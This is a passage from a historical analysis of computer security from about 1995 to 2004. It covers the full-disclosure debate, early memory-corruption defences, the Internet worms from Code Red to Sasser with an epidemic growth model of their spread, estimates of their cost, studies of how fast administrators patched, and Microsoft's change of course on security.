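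The CERT records that Arbaugh and colleagues studied support Ranum on one point, because the large waves of break-ins came after someone had released a script. They also show how little secrecy could achieve, since the University of Washington's silence about its 1998 mail-server flaw gave users only six days. The records could not settle the argument, because intruders who quietly used an undisclosed flaw were much less likely to appear in them, which made the harm from secrecy harder to count than the harm from publication.

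Some people preferred to share flaws privately. From 1989 to 1991 Neil Gorsuch ran Zardoz, a semi-private mailing list about them, and hackers traded exploits among themselves. An unpublished exploit kept its value because nobody was writing a patch for it. In early 2001 a group of hackers based in Iceland started the Anti-Security Movement, which called for an end to full disclosure. Its anonymous manifesto argued that each exploit on Bugtraq let young people all over the world attack unprepared administrators, and that systems would be safer if exploits stayed private.

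This was close to Ranum's argument, but many observers suspected that the hackers wanted to keep the exploits for their own use. Some supporters openly had other aims. One wrote that a completely secure Internet would be like a police state, because nobody could resist those in charge. In 2002 an associated campaign called Project Mayhem tried to break into the computers of prominent security experts, and published private files and e-mails as trophies. If its members used unpublished exploits, their attacks showed, as their opponents had argued, that secrecy did not keep exploits out of dangerous hands.

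### The row over SATAN

Farmer and Venema's scanner, SATAN, was an early test of what happens when everyone can examine a network the way an attacker does. Their *What SATAN Is* (1995) explains that the program reported common network problems without exploiting them, and gave a tutorial on how to fix each one. They released SATAN to selected experts on 24 February 1995, to some major sites on 15 March, when the documentation became public, and to everyone else on 5 April.

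The press expected a disaster. On the day of the release, The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". CERT (1995) had examined an advance copy and published an advisory two days earlier, which gave administrators a little time to prepare.

The disaster did not happen. Within five days, Ley (1995) and Klaus (1995) were discussing why on Bugtraq, under the ironic heading "SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE". One explanation was that SATAN needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, and had crashed on a machine with 16. Another was that it had never been designed to exploit anything.

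Five days is too short a test, but Howard's count of incidents in the CERT files also fell slightly in 1995, after years of rapid growth. This makes it very unlikely that the predicted wave of attacks happened. It does not show that SATAN made the Internet safer, since many other things affected the count, and intruders did use SATAN.

The hopes that SATAN would improve defence also went largely unmet. When Farmer surveyed the web in late 1996, SATAN had been available free of charge for about 20 months, yet he still found serious problems on almost a third of the prominent sites. SATAN had made flaws easy to find, but somebody still had to care about them and spend time fixing them. More people may have done so later. O'Reilly's announcement *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998) presented the tool as a powerful aid for administrators who were increasingly worried about intruders.

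### Early protections against memory corruption

Defenders also tried to make flaws harder to exploit without having to find them first. When a program starts a subtask, it stores a return address, which marks where to resume afterwards, in an area of memory called the stack. The memory-corruption exploits that Aleph One had explained in 1996 replaced this address so that the program resumed in code the attacker had placed on the stack.

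On 12 April 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer offered a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that stopped programs from running code on the stack. He reported in *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission* (1997) that he had used it for a day and that everything worked "except for the exploits".

Other programmers doubted that this would last. A contributor posting as Systemkennung Linux (1997) recalled that Linus Torvalds, who decided what went into Linux, had opposed such a change because it would break a lot of software. Some programs had legitimate reasons to run code on the stack, and so did Linux itself when it interrupted a program to deliver a message. Meissner (1997), who worked on compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run, hoped that Torvalds would not accept the patch without a way to turn it off. But Ts'o argued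 in *non-executable stack* that web and mail servers had no need to run code on the stack, so he saw no reason to expose them to the risk.

Solar Designer added configuration options to his patch in May. In June he wrote that some memory-corruption flaws remained exploitable, because an attacker could still run code elsewhere in memory. He thought the patch was worth having if it made at least some flaws unexploitable.

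Crispin Cowan and colleagues changed the compiler so that programs placed a check value beside the return address and inspected it before jumping to that address. An overlong input that reached the return address would normally damage the check value too, and the program would stop. Owners had to recompile their programs but not rewrite them. *StackGuard* (1998) claimed that this "virtually eliminates" such vulnerabilities while slowing programs only modestly.

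That claim was too strong. When Cowan announced the tool on Bugtraq in December 1997, Newsham (1997) objected that it protected only the return address and that attackers could also overwrite other data. Cowan (1997) agreed but said it stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain. This was a considerable benefit in the 1990s, because most intruders ran ready-made exploits and could not have adapted them.

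Most makers still did not adopt either protection. They would have had to test or rebuild their products and deal with customers whose software had stopped working, all for a defence that a skilled attacker could sometimes get around. Customers would have benefited most, but they rarely asked for these protections. In 1998, 9 of the 13 advisories that CERT issued involved the kind of flaw the protections addressed.

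### Warnings and deadlines

On 19 May 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht testified before a US Senate committee. The National Security Archive's *When Hackers Went to the Hill* (2019) calls this the Senate's first hearing on cybersecurity. One member, Mudge, told the senators that the group could take down the Internet in 30 minutes. The hackers said they could do this by interfering with the links between long-distance telephone carriers, and that the disruption would last a couple of days.

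Nobody tested this claim, and the group, which sold a password-cracking program, benefited from the attention. CBS News reported that some experts thought its broader claims, such as that it could interrupt electricity grids, might be exaggerated. The computer scientist Peter Neumann, who had no such reputation to promote, was just as gloomy at the same hearing. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998), he testified that few people would admit the need for drastic change until there were highly visible disasters.

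By 2000 people on both sides of the disclosure argument were trying to replace improvised decisions with rules. Jeff Forristal, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy, published RFPolicy, which gave software makers five working days to answer a report of a flaw. If a maker did not answer, the finder was free to publish, but a maker that stayed in touch could expect more time. In October CERT/CC (2000) began publishing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list about Windows flaws, told Government Technology that CERT was trying to dispel the belief that it "knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor".

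CERT still refused to publish exploits. Its analyst Hernan told NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure* that exploits went beyond what anyone needed to secure a system. Yet both policies moved towards the compromise that Hartman's respondents had favoured in 1994, in which the maker hears about a flaw first and the public soon afterwards. The policies put pressure on makers to write patches, but not on owners to install them, which Ranum's column of December 2000 described as one of the biggest problems with patches.

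## The worms of 2001 to 2004 and how fast they spread

In 2001 worms began to break into hundreds of thousands of machines, mostly because the owners had not installed patches. Accounts of these outbreaks often include ILOVEYOU, which spread around the world on 4 May 2000 by getting people to run an e-mail attachment rather than by breaking into their machines. The e-mail usually came from someone the recipient knew, and the attached program, once run, mailed copies of itself to the recipient's contacts. On 10 May GAO told Congress that recipients who did not run the attachment were safe.

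Enough people ran the e-mail virus to cause a lot of trouble. According to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000), only 7 of the 20 federal agencies that GAO interviewed escaped widespread infection, and the health department received about three million copies. A warning centre for banks alerted its members at 3 a.m., but the FBI's centre for such attacks did not issue a notice until 11 a.m.

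An e-mail worm spreads only when somebody reads the message and falls for it, while an exploit worm can spread as fast as machines can send it. Healey's retrospective list of outbreaks from these years includes both kinds. Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Klez, Sobig and MyDoom travelled mainly by e-mail, Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser exploited flaws over the network, and Nimda did both.

### Automating exploits that already existed

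Three months before ILOVEYOU, a teenager known as Mafiaboy launched denial-of-service attacks on the websites of Amazon, eBay, Yahoo and other companies. He used many other computers he had broken into to send the sites more traffic than they could handle. The attacks led to what Healey calls the first White House summit on cybersecurity. In the 1990s, intruders had mostly wanted an ordinary machine for its disk space. Now they could also use it in attacks like these, which gave them a reason to capture as many machines as possible.

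A worm could take over vulnerable machines without further work by its author. The Morris worm had done so in 1988, and a few small Linux worms revived the idea: ADM in 1998, Ramen in January 2001 and Lion in March 2001. According to *Lion Worm* (2005), Ramen and Lion both used exploits that other people had already published. Ramen combined three, each by a different person, and Lion used one. The worm authors added the parts that searched for new victims and copied the worm to them. The Linux worms did not spread widely because each could attack only certain programs on Linux machines.

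### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a memory-corruption flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft released a patch the same month. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared on 12 July. Two eEye employees analyzed it overnight and named it Code Red, after the soft drink that kept them awake. The worm spread slowly because its author had made a mistake in the code that chose targets. Every copy went through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that older copies had already tried.

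A corrected version of the worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The outbreak stopped at midnight only because the worm's author had programmed it to switch from spreading to attacking the White House website on the 20th of each month.

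Moore and colleagues worked at CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that measures Internet traffic. They had access to a block of about 1 in 256 of all Internet addresses, almost all of them unused. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so nearly all traffic to one comes from faults, attacks or people searching for vulnerable machines. An infected machine tried about 11 random addresses a second, so it reached the block every 23 seconds on average. The researchers could therefore identify most infected machines quickly without connecting to them.

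This method works well for a single day but badly for longer periods. Between 2 and 16 August the researchers saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many Internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could appear under many addresses. The method could also undercount, because a whole office could share one address.

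Many of the victims did not know that they had a web server. The number of active copies of the worm rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, as people went home and switched off their computers. Companies usually leave their real web servers on at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers with a web server that was on by default. Software makers had long preferred such defaults because they were convenient, but users were unlikely to patch software they did not know was running.

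The researchers also checked 10,000 of the infected addresses every day to see whether owners had patched their machines. The patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July, even though newspapers and television had warned that Code Red would start again on 1 August. The share was 32% when the worm returned, and then rose to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the machines in Britain and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

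On 4 August someone released Code Red II, an unrelated program that exploited the same flaw. It left a back door that let other people take full control of an infected machine. It also tried nearby addresses more often than distant ones, so if it got past a company's firewall, it could spread quickly among the computers inside.

### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread of Code Red with an equation that biologists use for epidemics:

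da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and t is the time in hours. The left-hand side is the rate at which that share grows. K is the number of victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The equation includes the factor a because every infected machine joins the search, and the factor (1 − a) because the search gets harder as fewer uninfected machines remain.

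With 100,000 vulnerable machines and K equal to 1.8, a worm that has infected 1,000 machines infects about 1,780 more per hour. The rate peaks at 45,000 per hour when half the machines are infected. At 99,000 infected machines, the rate is back down to about 1,780 per hour, because 99 out of every 100 vulnerable machines the worm finds are already infected. The total number of infected machines follows an S-shaped curve over time.

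The doubling time follows from the early part of the curve. While a is very small, (1 − a) is almost 1, and the equation becomes da/dt = K a. Its solution is

a(t) = a₀ e^(Kt)

where a₀ is the share at the start. The infected share has doubled when e^(Kt) equals 2, which happens after

t = ln 2 / K ≈ 0.69 / K

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the hourly number of Code Red probes reaching one organisation on 19 July and found a K of about 1.8 per hour. Moore and colleagues fitted it to their count of infected machines and got 1.6. At these rates, the number of infected machines initially doubled every 23 minutes by the first fit and every 26 minutes by the second.

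The usual figure for Code Red's doubling time is about 37 minutes. It appears in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a report on a faster worm of January 2003, and is probably a slip. If K is 1.6 per hour, an infected machine takes 1/K, or 37.5 minutes, on average to find its first victim. The doubling time is ln 2/K, or about 26 minutes. It is shorter because some machines find a victim early, and these victims start searching at once. After 37.5 minutes the total has grown by a factor of e, about 2.7.

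The same report contains good evidence for this explanation. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy of Slammer infected seven machines a minute at first, which they equated with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Sixty seconds divided by seven is 8.6, so they again gave 1/K, when the true doubling time would be about 6 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) also fitted the curve to firewall records in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, whose printed version gives K as 6.7 per minute, which leads to nearly the same doubling time.

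The timing of Code Red also fits the shorter doubling time, 23 minutes. The curve of Staniford and colleagues reaches its halfway point just before 17:00 UTC, about seven hours after the outbreak began. Under the equation, an outbreak that starts with one machine reaches half of 359,000 in about seven hours if the early doubling time is 23 minutes, and in more than eleven hours if it is 37 minutes.

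The equation also predicts the peak rate, which is K/4 times the number of vulnerable machines. For Code Red this gives between 2,400 and 2,700 new infections a minute, reasonably close to the 2,000 that Moore and colleagues saw before a gap in their data. The model comes this close despite its simple assumptions that every infected machine searches equally fast, picks targets at random and stays infected. It also leaves out patching during the outbreak and spread inside private networks, so it does not suit worms that target nearby addresses more often.

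The equation is less reliable for measuring patching. When Code Red returned on 1 August, K had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7. K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly more than half of them had disappeared since July. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected machines that day, more than three-quarters of the July total, and their survey found only 32% patched. These direct counts are better evidence. K could have fallen for other reasons, such as Internet providers blocking some of the worm's traffic.

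### Nimda and Slammer

Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001 and spread in at least five ways. It exploited a flaw in IIS that had been public since 2000, mailed itself as an attachment, copied itself into shared folders, and entered through back doors left by Code Red II and another worm. It also altered the pages on infected web servers so that they attacked visitors' computers. Nimda's attempts to infect machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second within half an hour.

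No good count of Nimda's victims exists. By the time Staniford and colleagues wrote, the Berkeley laboratory had confirmed attacks from 63,000 infected machines. That count included only machines that had attacked the laboratory's web servers, and Nimda spread widely behind firewalls through mail and shared folders. Most firewalls let mail through and relied on the mail server to remove anything dangerous, but the server could not recognise a new worm for the first minutes or hours. Cheswick had warned in 1990 that a worm that got past a network's outer defences could go on to the poorly protected machines inside, and Nimda did this on a large scale.

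Worms also attacked software not made by Microsoft. In September 2002, the Slapper worm used a known flaw to attack Linux web servers. *An Analysis of the Slapper Worm* (2003) describes it as the first worm to link its copies in their own network.

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a memory-corruption flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had existed since July 2002. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines it could reach. Moore and colleagues saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour. They treated this as a minimum, because a bug in how the worm chose targets kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

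Slammer spread about a hundred times as fast as Code Red, though it had fewer machines to infect. A copy of Code Red had to wait for each target to answer before it could send the exploit. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so each copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After three minutes the worm was sending 55 million packets a second in total, and its growth slowed because parts of the network could carry no more.

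Most of the harm came from this traffic, which cut off whole organisations and crashed network equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and in Bellevue, Washington, the terminals that emergency operators used to enter calls failed. Many networks blocked the packets within an hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented few infections, because Slammer had already reached nearly all the vulnerable machines.

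Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a worm could spread faster than people could respond. Bradner (2003) recalled after Slammer that some readers had been sceptical, but wrote that events had "more than vindicated" the warning.

### Blaster, Witty and Sasser

Before 2003 the big worms attacked server programs, which most people did not deliberately run. On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw in a part of Windows that was also switched on in ordinary desktop computers. Robert Graham was then chief scientist of Internet Security Systems (ISS), a company that sold protection against such attacks. He recalls in Errata Security's *10 years of Blaster* (2013) that Microsoft and the flaw's discoverers kept the details secret, but that he and a colleague each found the flaw within an hour. Graham worked through the affected part of Windows, while his colleague compared the patched software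 with the old version and had a rough working exploit about three hours later.

Graham expected a public exploit within a week and a worm the day after that. A Chinese group published an exploit on 25 July, and Blaster appeared on 11 August. Graham wrote his account ten years later and gives the wrong date for Microsoft's announcement, so the hours he reports may not be exact either. The account still suggests that in 2003 a well-prepared team could already turn a patch into an exploit in an afternoon. Carlini and colleagues' figure of "days to weeks" for this work may fit a single skilled researcher better than a team of specialists who had been waiting for the flaw.

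Estimates of Blaster's reach differ more than a hundredfold. Researchers who watched unused internet addresses saw about 106,000 infected machines in a day, which led to the common figure of 100,000. Graham calls such low estimates nonsense because, he says, the US Defense Department alone had more infected machines than that. He puts the total at well over 10 million. According to Microsoft figures reported in TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*, the company's update service found the worm on more than 16 million systems from January 2004, and about 8 million of them used the service to install the patch.

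Microsoft's figures for Blaster, in the millions, are more believable because Microsoft could inspect the machines, while remote monitoring misses any machine whose traffic a firewall or provider blocks. But Microsoft's figures cover several months and may include machines infected long after the first outbreak. The 359,000 figure for Code Red also came from remote monitoring, so it is not directly comparable with Microsoft's Blaster figures.

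Graham had also predicted that the worm would bring down the Internet. It did not, which he attributes to its author's incompetence. Copies often failed to reach their targets once the network became congested, which kept the congestion from getting worse.

The next major worm, Witty, attacked security software. On 18 March 2004 ISS and eEye announced a memory-corruption flaw in several ISS firewall products, and ISS released corrected versions. The worm began to spread the following evening. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, found that it infected most of the vulnerable machines within 45 minutes, and put the total number infected at 12,000 at most. Witty overwrote randomly chosen parts of the hard disk until the machine stopped working. Half of the infected machines had stopped sending traffic within twelve hours, mainly, Shannon and Moore thought, because the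 worm had crashed them.

In *Witty once more*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Mikko Hypponen thought the estimate of 12,000 infected machines was too low, because the worm destroyed some machines before anyone could detect them and others sat behind a second firewall that hid their traffic. Even if the true number was several times higher, Witty's targets were few compared with the users of Microsoft's software.

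Researchers also disagree about how Witty began. CAIDA's monitor saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. A single copy picking addresses at random would have had practically no chance of finding that many of the 12,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets or with machines he had already broken into.

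Graham's *The (wrong) theory* (Errata Security, 2014) offers another explanation. Some ISS products watched all the traffic on a network, so a packet could infect them even if it was addressed to a different machine. Graham, a former ISS executive, estimates that such products on Defense Department networks watched about 10% of all Internet addresses. If so, one of the first few random packets would have infected one of them. Fast connections then carried the worm to the others. The 10% is a guess, but even 1% would make a fast start likely. Shannon and Moore's calculation assumes that each packet could infect only the machine it was addressed to.

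Witty's victims had bought a firewall, as experts advised, and then had one day to update it. Shannon and Moore wrote that the "patch model for Internet security has failed spectacularly". This is fair for Witty, because few people can install every update within a day. The earlier worms are weaker evidence, because owners had weeks to install the patch for Code Red and six months for Slammer, and the patches would have worked if people had used them.

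Sasser appeared on 30 April 2004 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had announced on 13 April. In the days before the worm appeared, attackers were already exploiting the flaw to take over machines with remotely controlled programs called bots. Network Computing's *Fast-Spreading Worm Has Infected As Many As 1 Million PCs* (2004) gives ISS's early estimate of 500,000 to a million infections. The first versions made computers restart repeatedly. Graham thought Sasser was better written than Blaster, and attributed its smaller reach to the firewalls people had set up since Blaster. A Microsoft manager said in eWeek's *Sasser* that recovery took five days, compared with 38 for Blaster.

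| Worm | Flaw public | Outbreak | Gap | Machines infected | Speed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days | about 359,000 | under 14 hours | heavy traffic, planned attack on the White House website |
| Nimda | 2000 | 18 September 2001 | over 8 months | at least 63,000 | full rate at one site in half an hour | spread behind firewalls |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 6 months | at least 75,000 | 90% of targets in 10 minutes | network failures |
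| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | 100,000 to 16 million | peak within about 8 hours | infected ordinary desktops |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 day | about 12,000 | 45 minutes | destroyed data |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days | 500,000 to 1 million | several days | repeated restarts |

### Why these worms reached so many machines

By 2001 a single exploit could reach far more machines than in the 1990s. Each flaw in Siri's survey of Unix machines affected about 25,000 machines on average, spread over different systems and processors. Code Red used one exploit on 359,000 nearly identical installations, and Graham estimates that more than 100 million desktops were vulnerable to Blaster.

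In the growth equation, K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so if Code Red had had only 25,000 targets, its K would have been about 0.125 per hour instead of 1.8. It would have taken more than three days to infect half of them, instead of seven hours. Administrators would have had time to hear about the worm and disconnect their machines. The small Linux worms may have stayed small partly for this reason.

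Slammer and Witty sent packets so fast that small size no longer protected a group of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues wrote that attackers had not previously considered populations of 20,000 machines or fewer promising targets for a worm, but that a worm like Slammer could infect such a population in under an hour. Witty did so eight months later.

The cost per target, c in the condition for a profitable attack, fell to almost nothing because the victims' machines sent the attacks. One machine sending 4,000 packets a second would need twelve days to send one to every address on the Internet. Slammer infected tens of thousands of machines, which together covered most of the Internet in minutes, and its author paid for none of them. An intruder in 1998 could scan millions of addresses with a script, but still had to run the scan and then use the results.

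The fixed cost, F, was often low as well. Slammer's author took much of the code from a published exploit. Moore and colleagues judged the author's skill "decent, but not remarkable", and found three small mistakes in the code that chose targets. Blaster's author also copied from a published exploit, and Graham found pieces of other people's code in the rest of the program. Published exploits let many more people build worms than the few who could write a remote exploit from scratch.

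The gap between the announcement of a flaw and the worm that exploited it shrank, but not steadily. It was 31 days for Code Red, more than eight months for Nimda, six months for Slammer, 26 days for Blaster, one day for Witty and 17 days for Sasser. The last three, from August 2003 onwards, all appeared sooner after the announcement than the first three, but six worms are too few to establish a trend, and Witty's single day was exceptional. The delay also depended on when somebody published an exploit and when somebody else decided to use it. Graham's team had an exploit for the Blaster flaw almost four weeks before the worm appeared.

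None of this explains why people released the worms. There is no sign that any of the six earned its author money. Nobody has identified Slammer's author, and there is no hint of a motive in its code. Witty destroyed the machines it captured, so it was useless to anyone who wanted to keep them. Bots were better suited to making money. In 2004, Shannon and Moore already considered networks of bots a "more sinister menace" than worms, because their owners could stay hidden and change what the captured machines did.

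### What the worms cost

Healey puts the losses from the worms of 1999 to 2004 at more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars, based on work by Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 published estimates for 24 large cyber attacks since 1998 and chose a figure for each attack. Many of the estimates came from popular "worst viruses ever" articles. For ten of the attacks, he found only one estimate or several identical ones. He says his choices of figures were subjective and invites other researchers to make their own.

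Much of the $250 billion comes from worms that tricked people. Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* describes an earlier version of the data, in which the two most expensive attacks were the e-mail worms MyDoom, at $66.6 billion in 2023 dollars, and SoBig, at $65.2 billion. Together they come to about $140 billion in 2025 dollars if prices rise by 3% a year, the rate Johansmeyer used in War on the Rocks. That is more than half of Healey's total, even without ILOVEYOU or Melissa. All the other attacks of 2003 and 2004 came to about $55 billion in the earlier data, so Slammer, Blaster, Witty and Sasser together cannot have cost more than that.

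Healey cites the total to show how much damage vulnerable software did in those years, and writes that vulnerability, not deception, drove insecurity. By deception he mainly means intruders who hide for months, which the e-mail worms did not do. But those worms did depend on deceiving people into opening an attachment, and patching every flaw in Windows would not have stopped that.

The individual figures are also very uncertain. Seqrite, a security company, published a list of attacks that its writer remembered, with MyDoom at about $38 billion. Raising that by 3% a year from 2004 to 2023 gives the $66.6 billion in Johansmeyer's data. Johansmeyer could probably have found the $38 billion figure elsewhere, because writers of such articles copy from one another, but neither he nor Seqrite explains how it was first calculated. An estimate for SoBig from the time is much lower. Albanese, Wiacek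 and colleagues (2004), of the US National Security Agency, cited more than $2 billion for SoBig and Blaster together.

Estimates of Melissa's cost vary widely. The consultancy Computer Economics put it at $1.1 billion, a figure repeated in slides from Southern Methodist University (SMU, 2003). The FBI estimated $80 million, which Johansmeyer set aside as an outlier. At that estimate, about $170 million in 2025 dollars, Melissa would have fallen well below the $800 million minimum for inclusion in his data.

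Computer Economics also estimated that Code Red and Code Red II cost $2.6 billion, or more than $7,000 for each of the 359,000 infected machines. This seems high for a worm that mostly infected home and small-business computers, though the total may include checking and patching uninfected machines. Restarting a machine removed the original Code Red, but Code Red II took more work to clean up.

Some network engineers doubted that Code Red had done much harm to the Internet as a whole. In July 2001, as government agencies prepared to ask for more money, Donelan (2001) pointed out in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* that the Morris worm had infected a much larger share of the machines of its day. He asked whether Code Red or a train accident in Baltimore had affected the Internet more that month.

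## What changed after the worms, 2001 to 2006

The large exploit worms of 2001 to 2004 used flaws that already had patches, so their reach depended on how many computer owners had installed them. Eric Rescorla, a specialist in encryption software, measured how many had patched the flaw that the Slapper worm used against Linux web servers. He began before the worm appeared, so he could see how people responded first to a warning and then to an attack.

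### Warnings and attacks

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. On 30 July 2002 its developers announced a memory-corruption flaw that let a stranger take over the web server, and released a patch. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) describes following 891 servers from that day. He found them by using 10,000 random dictionary words to search Google for secure websites. Twice a day he sent each server a harmless test message that revealed whether it still had the flaw.

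He expected these administrators to do better than most. They had chosen to run security software, mostly on Unix, and the main suppliers of free operating systems had updates ready within two days.

| Time since the announcement | Share of servers fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 16% |
| 1 week | 20% or 23% (Rescorla gives both) |
| 2 weeks | less than a third |
| 27 days | about 40% |
| 45 days, when Slapper appeared | just over 40% |
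| Eventually, after Slapper (projected) | about two-thirds |

Rescorla fitted the first wave of patching with the curve

V = A e^(−Bt) + C

V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. V never falls below C, A is roughly the percentage of servers whose administrators respond, and B sets how fast they respond. He got A = 36, B = 0.11 and C = 60. Half of the administrators who responded had therefore done so after ln 2/0.11, or about six days. Faster responses from them would have helped little, because most of the danger came from the 60% of servers that nobody fixed. After the worm appeared, C fell to about 33.

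Rescorla concluded that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who patch when an exploit is circulating, and those who never patch. He had studied only one flaw and one worm. But patching had almost stopped for three weeks before Slapper and started again as soon as it appeared, so the worm very likely caused the second wave of patching. Code Red had a similar effect in August 2001, when the patched share of machines doubled within two weeks of the worm's return.

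Waiting for an exploit before patching was a reasonable policy, because patches sometimes broke things and many flaws never led to an attack. It suited the 1990s, when attacks often took months to arrive, and it still worked against Slapper for administrators who patched before the worm reached their servers. It failed four months later against Slammer, which reached nearly all its targets within ten minutes.

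Patching also went better when one person was responsible for many machines. After 27 days, 71% of the servers in groups of one to four were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of the 69 servers at Verio, a large hosting company. Another hosting company, Alabanza, had fixed none of its servers by then, but fixed all of them after the worm appeared.

Administrators could also have removed the danger by switching off an obsolete feature, which meant changing one setting and restarting the server. Only five servers consistently appeared to have the feature off. Rescorla suspected that the other administrators did not know about this option, since more than 90% of the suppliers' warnings did not mention it.

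### Microsoft's change of course

In the 1990s software makers had little reason to put security ahead of convenience. That changed for Microsoft when the Code Red and Nimda worms led some customers to reconsider using its web server. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls this in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In December 2001 Howard took part in a two-hour meeting to explain security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman.

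On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo about "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security", and that customers should get fixes automatically. The Register printed the memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), with a sarcastic introduction that said it might be a publicity exercise. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) explained how to judge Microsoft's progress, on the principle that trust has to be earned.

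The memo did lead to a lot of work. According to Healey, 8,500 employees stopped developing new features for Windows for two months, or about 1,400 years of working time. Howard and Lipner (2003) describe in *Inside the Windows security push* how the Windows team used this time to look for security problems in designs, code and documentation. Microsoft later extended this work to the whole development of a product. Its programmers had to list the ways someone might attack each part, check the code with automatic tools, and pass a final review by a separate team.

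The early results looked good. In the first 320 days after release, Microsoft issued 40 bulletins about "critical" or "important" flaws for Windows 2000 and only 9 for Windows Server 2003. Bulletins for its database software fell from 13 in the 15 months before a security-focused update to 3 in the 15 months after.

Microsoft wrote these bulletins and rated the severity of each flaw itself. It also had to re-rate the Windows 2000 bulletins because its severity scale had since changed, according to Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, called the samples small and said it was too early for conclusive claims. Still, a drop of more than three-quarters in two different products is unlikely to be just luck. Some of the drop may have come from switching off features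 that few customers needed, which also helped customers because attackers could no longer reach flaws in those features.

Work before release may also improve security more than fixing flaws one by one afterwards. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, however many its maker fixes. If so, each patch leaves the next flaw about as easy to find, so the attacker's fixed cost, F, hardly rises.

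More secure new products did not protect people who kept using older ones. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October 2003 that even if the company fixed every flaw overnight, there would still be 600 million computers in use, many of them running old versions.

### Monthly and automatic patches

Ballmer made that remark while announcing a new schedule for patches. Microsoft had been releasing them on unpredictable Wednesdays, and customers felt they had to stop other work each time. From October 2003 it released routine patches once a month and emergency patches immediately. A predictable schedule had been customers' most common request about patching, according to Microsoft's *10 years of Update Tuesdays* (2013), and other companies later adopted monthly updates.

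Patches had been hard to install. Naraine (2003), in *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*, reports that Ballmer admitted Microsoft had 68 different patching systems. Microsoft (2003) promised to cut these to two for its newer products, to let customers undo a patch that caused trouble, and to require 30% fewer restarts. These changes made patching easier and less disruptive, which weakened one of the best reasons to put it off.

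The drawback was that a finished fix now had to wait for the next monthly release date, as eWeek's *Microsofts Patch-A-Month Club* pointed out. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait is about two weeks. The wait does little harm while nobody else knows of the flaw, but an attacker who knows of it has two more weeks to use it. Ballmer said that attacks had very rarely come before the patch, and that attackers were using the patches as blueprints for finding the flaws. If he was right, having customers ready on the day of release mattered more than releasing each patch as early as possible. But he may have underestimated how often attacks came before the patch, because defenders were less likely to notice an attack through a flaw they did not know about.

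While a schedule helps administrators who intend to patch, automatic updating can also protect people who would never install patches themselves, like the owners of the last third of Rescorla's servers. Windows could already update itself, but Microsoft improved the feature in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a large free update released in August 2004. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), an alert that month from the government's warning centre, US-CERT, strongly recommended turning automatic updates on. Home users who did so left patching decisions to Microsoft, much as a hosting company's customers left them to the company. Many businesses still wanted to test patches first, because a faulty one could stop hundreds of machines at once.

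### Hiding machines from worms

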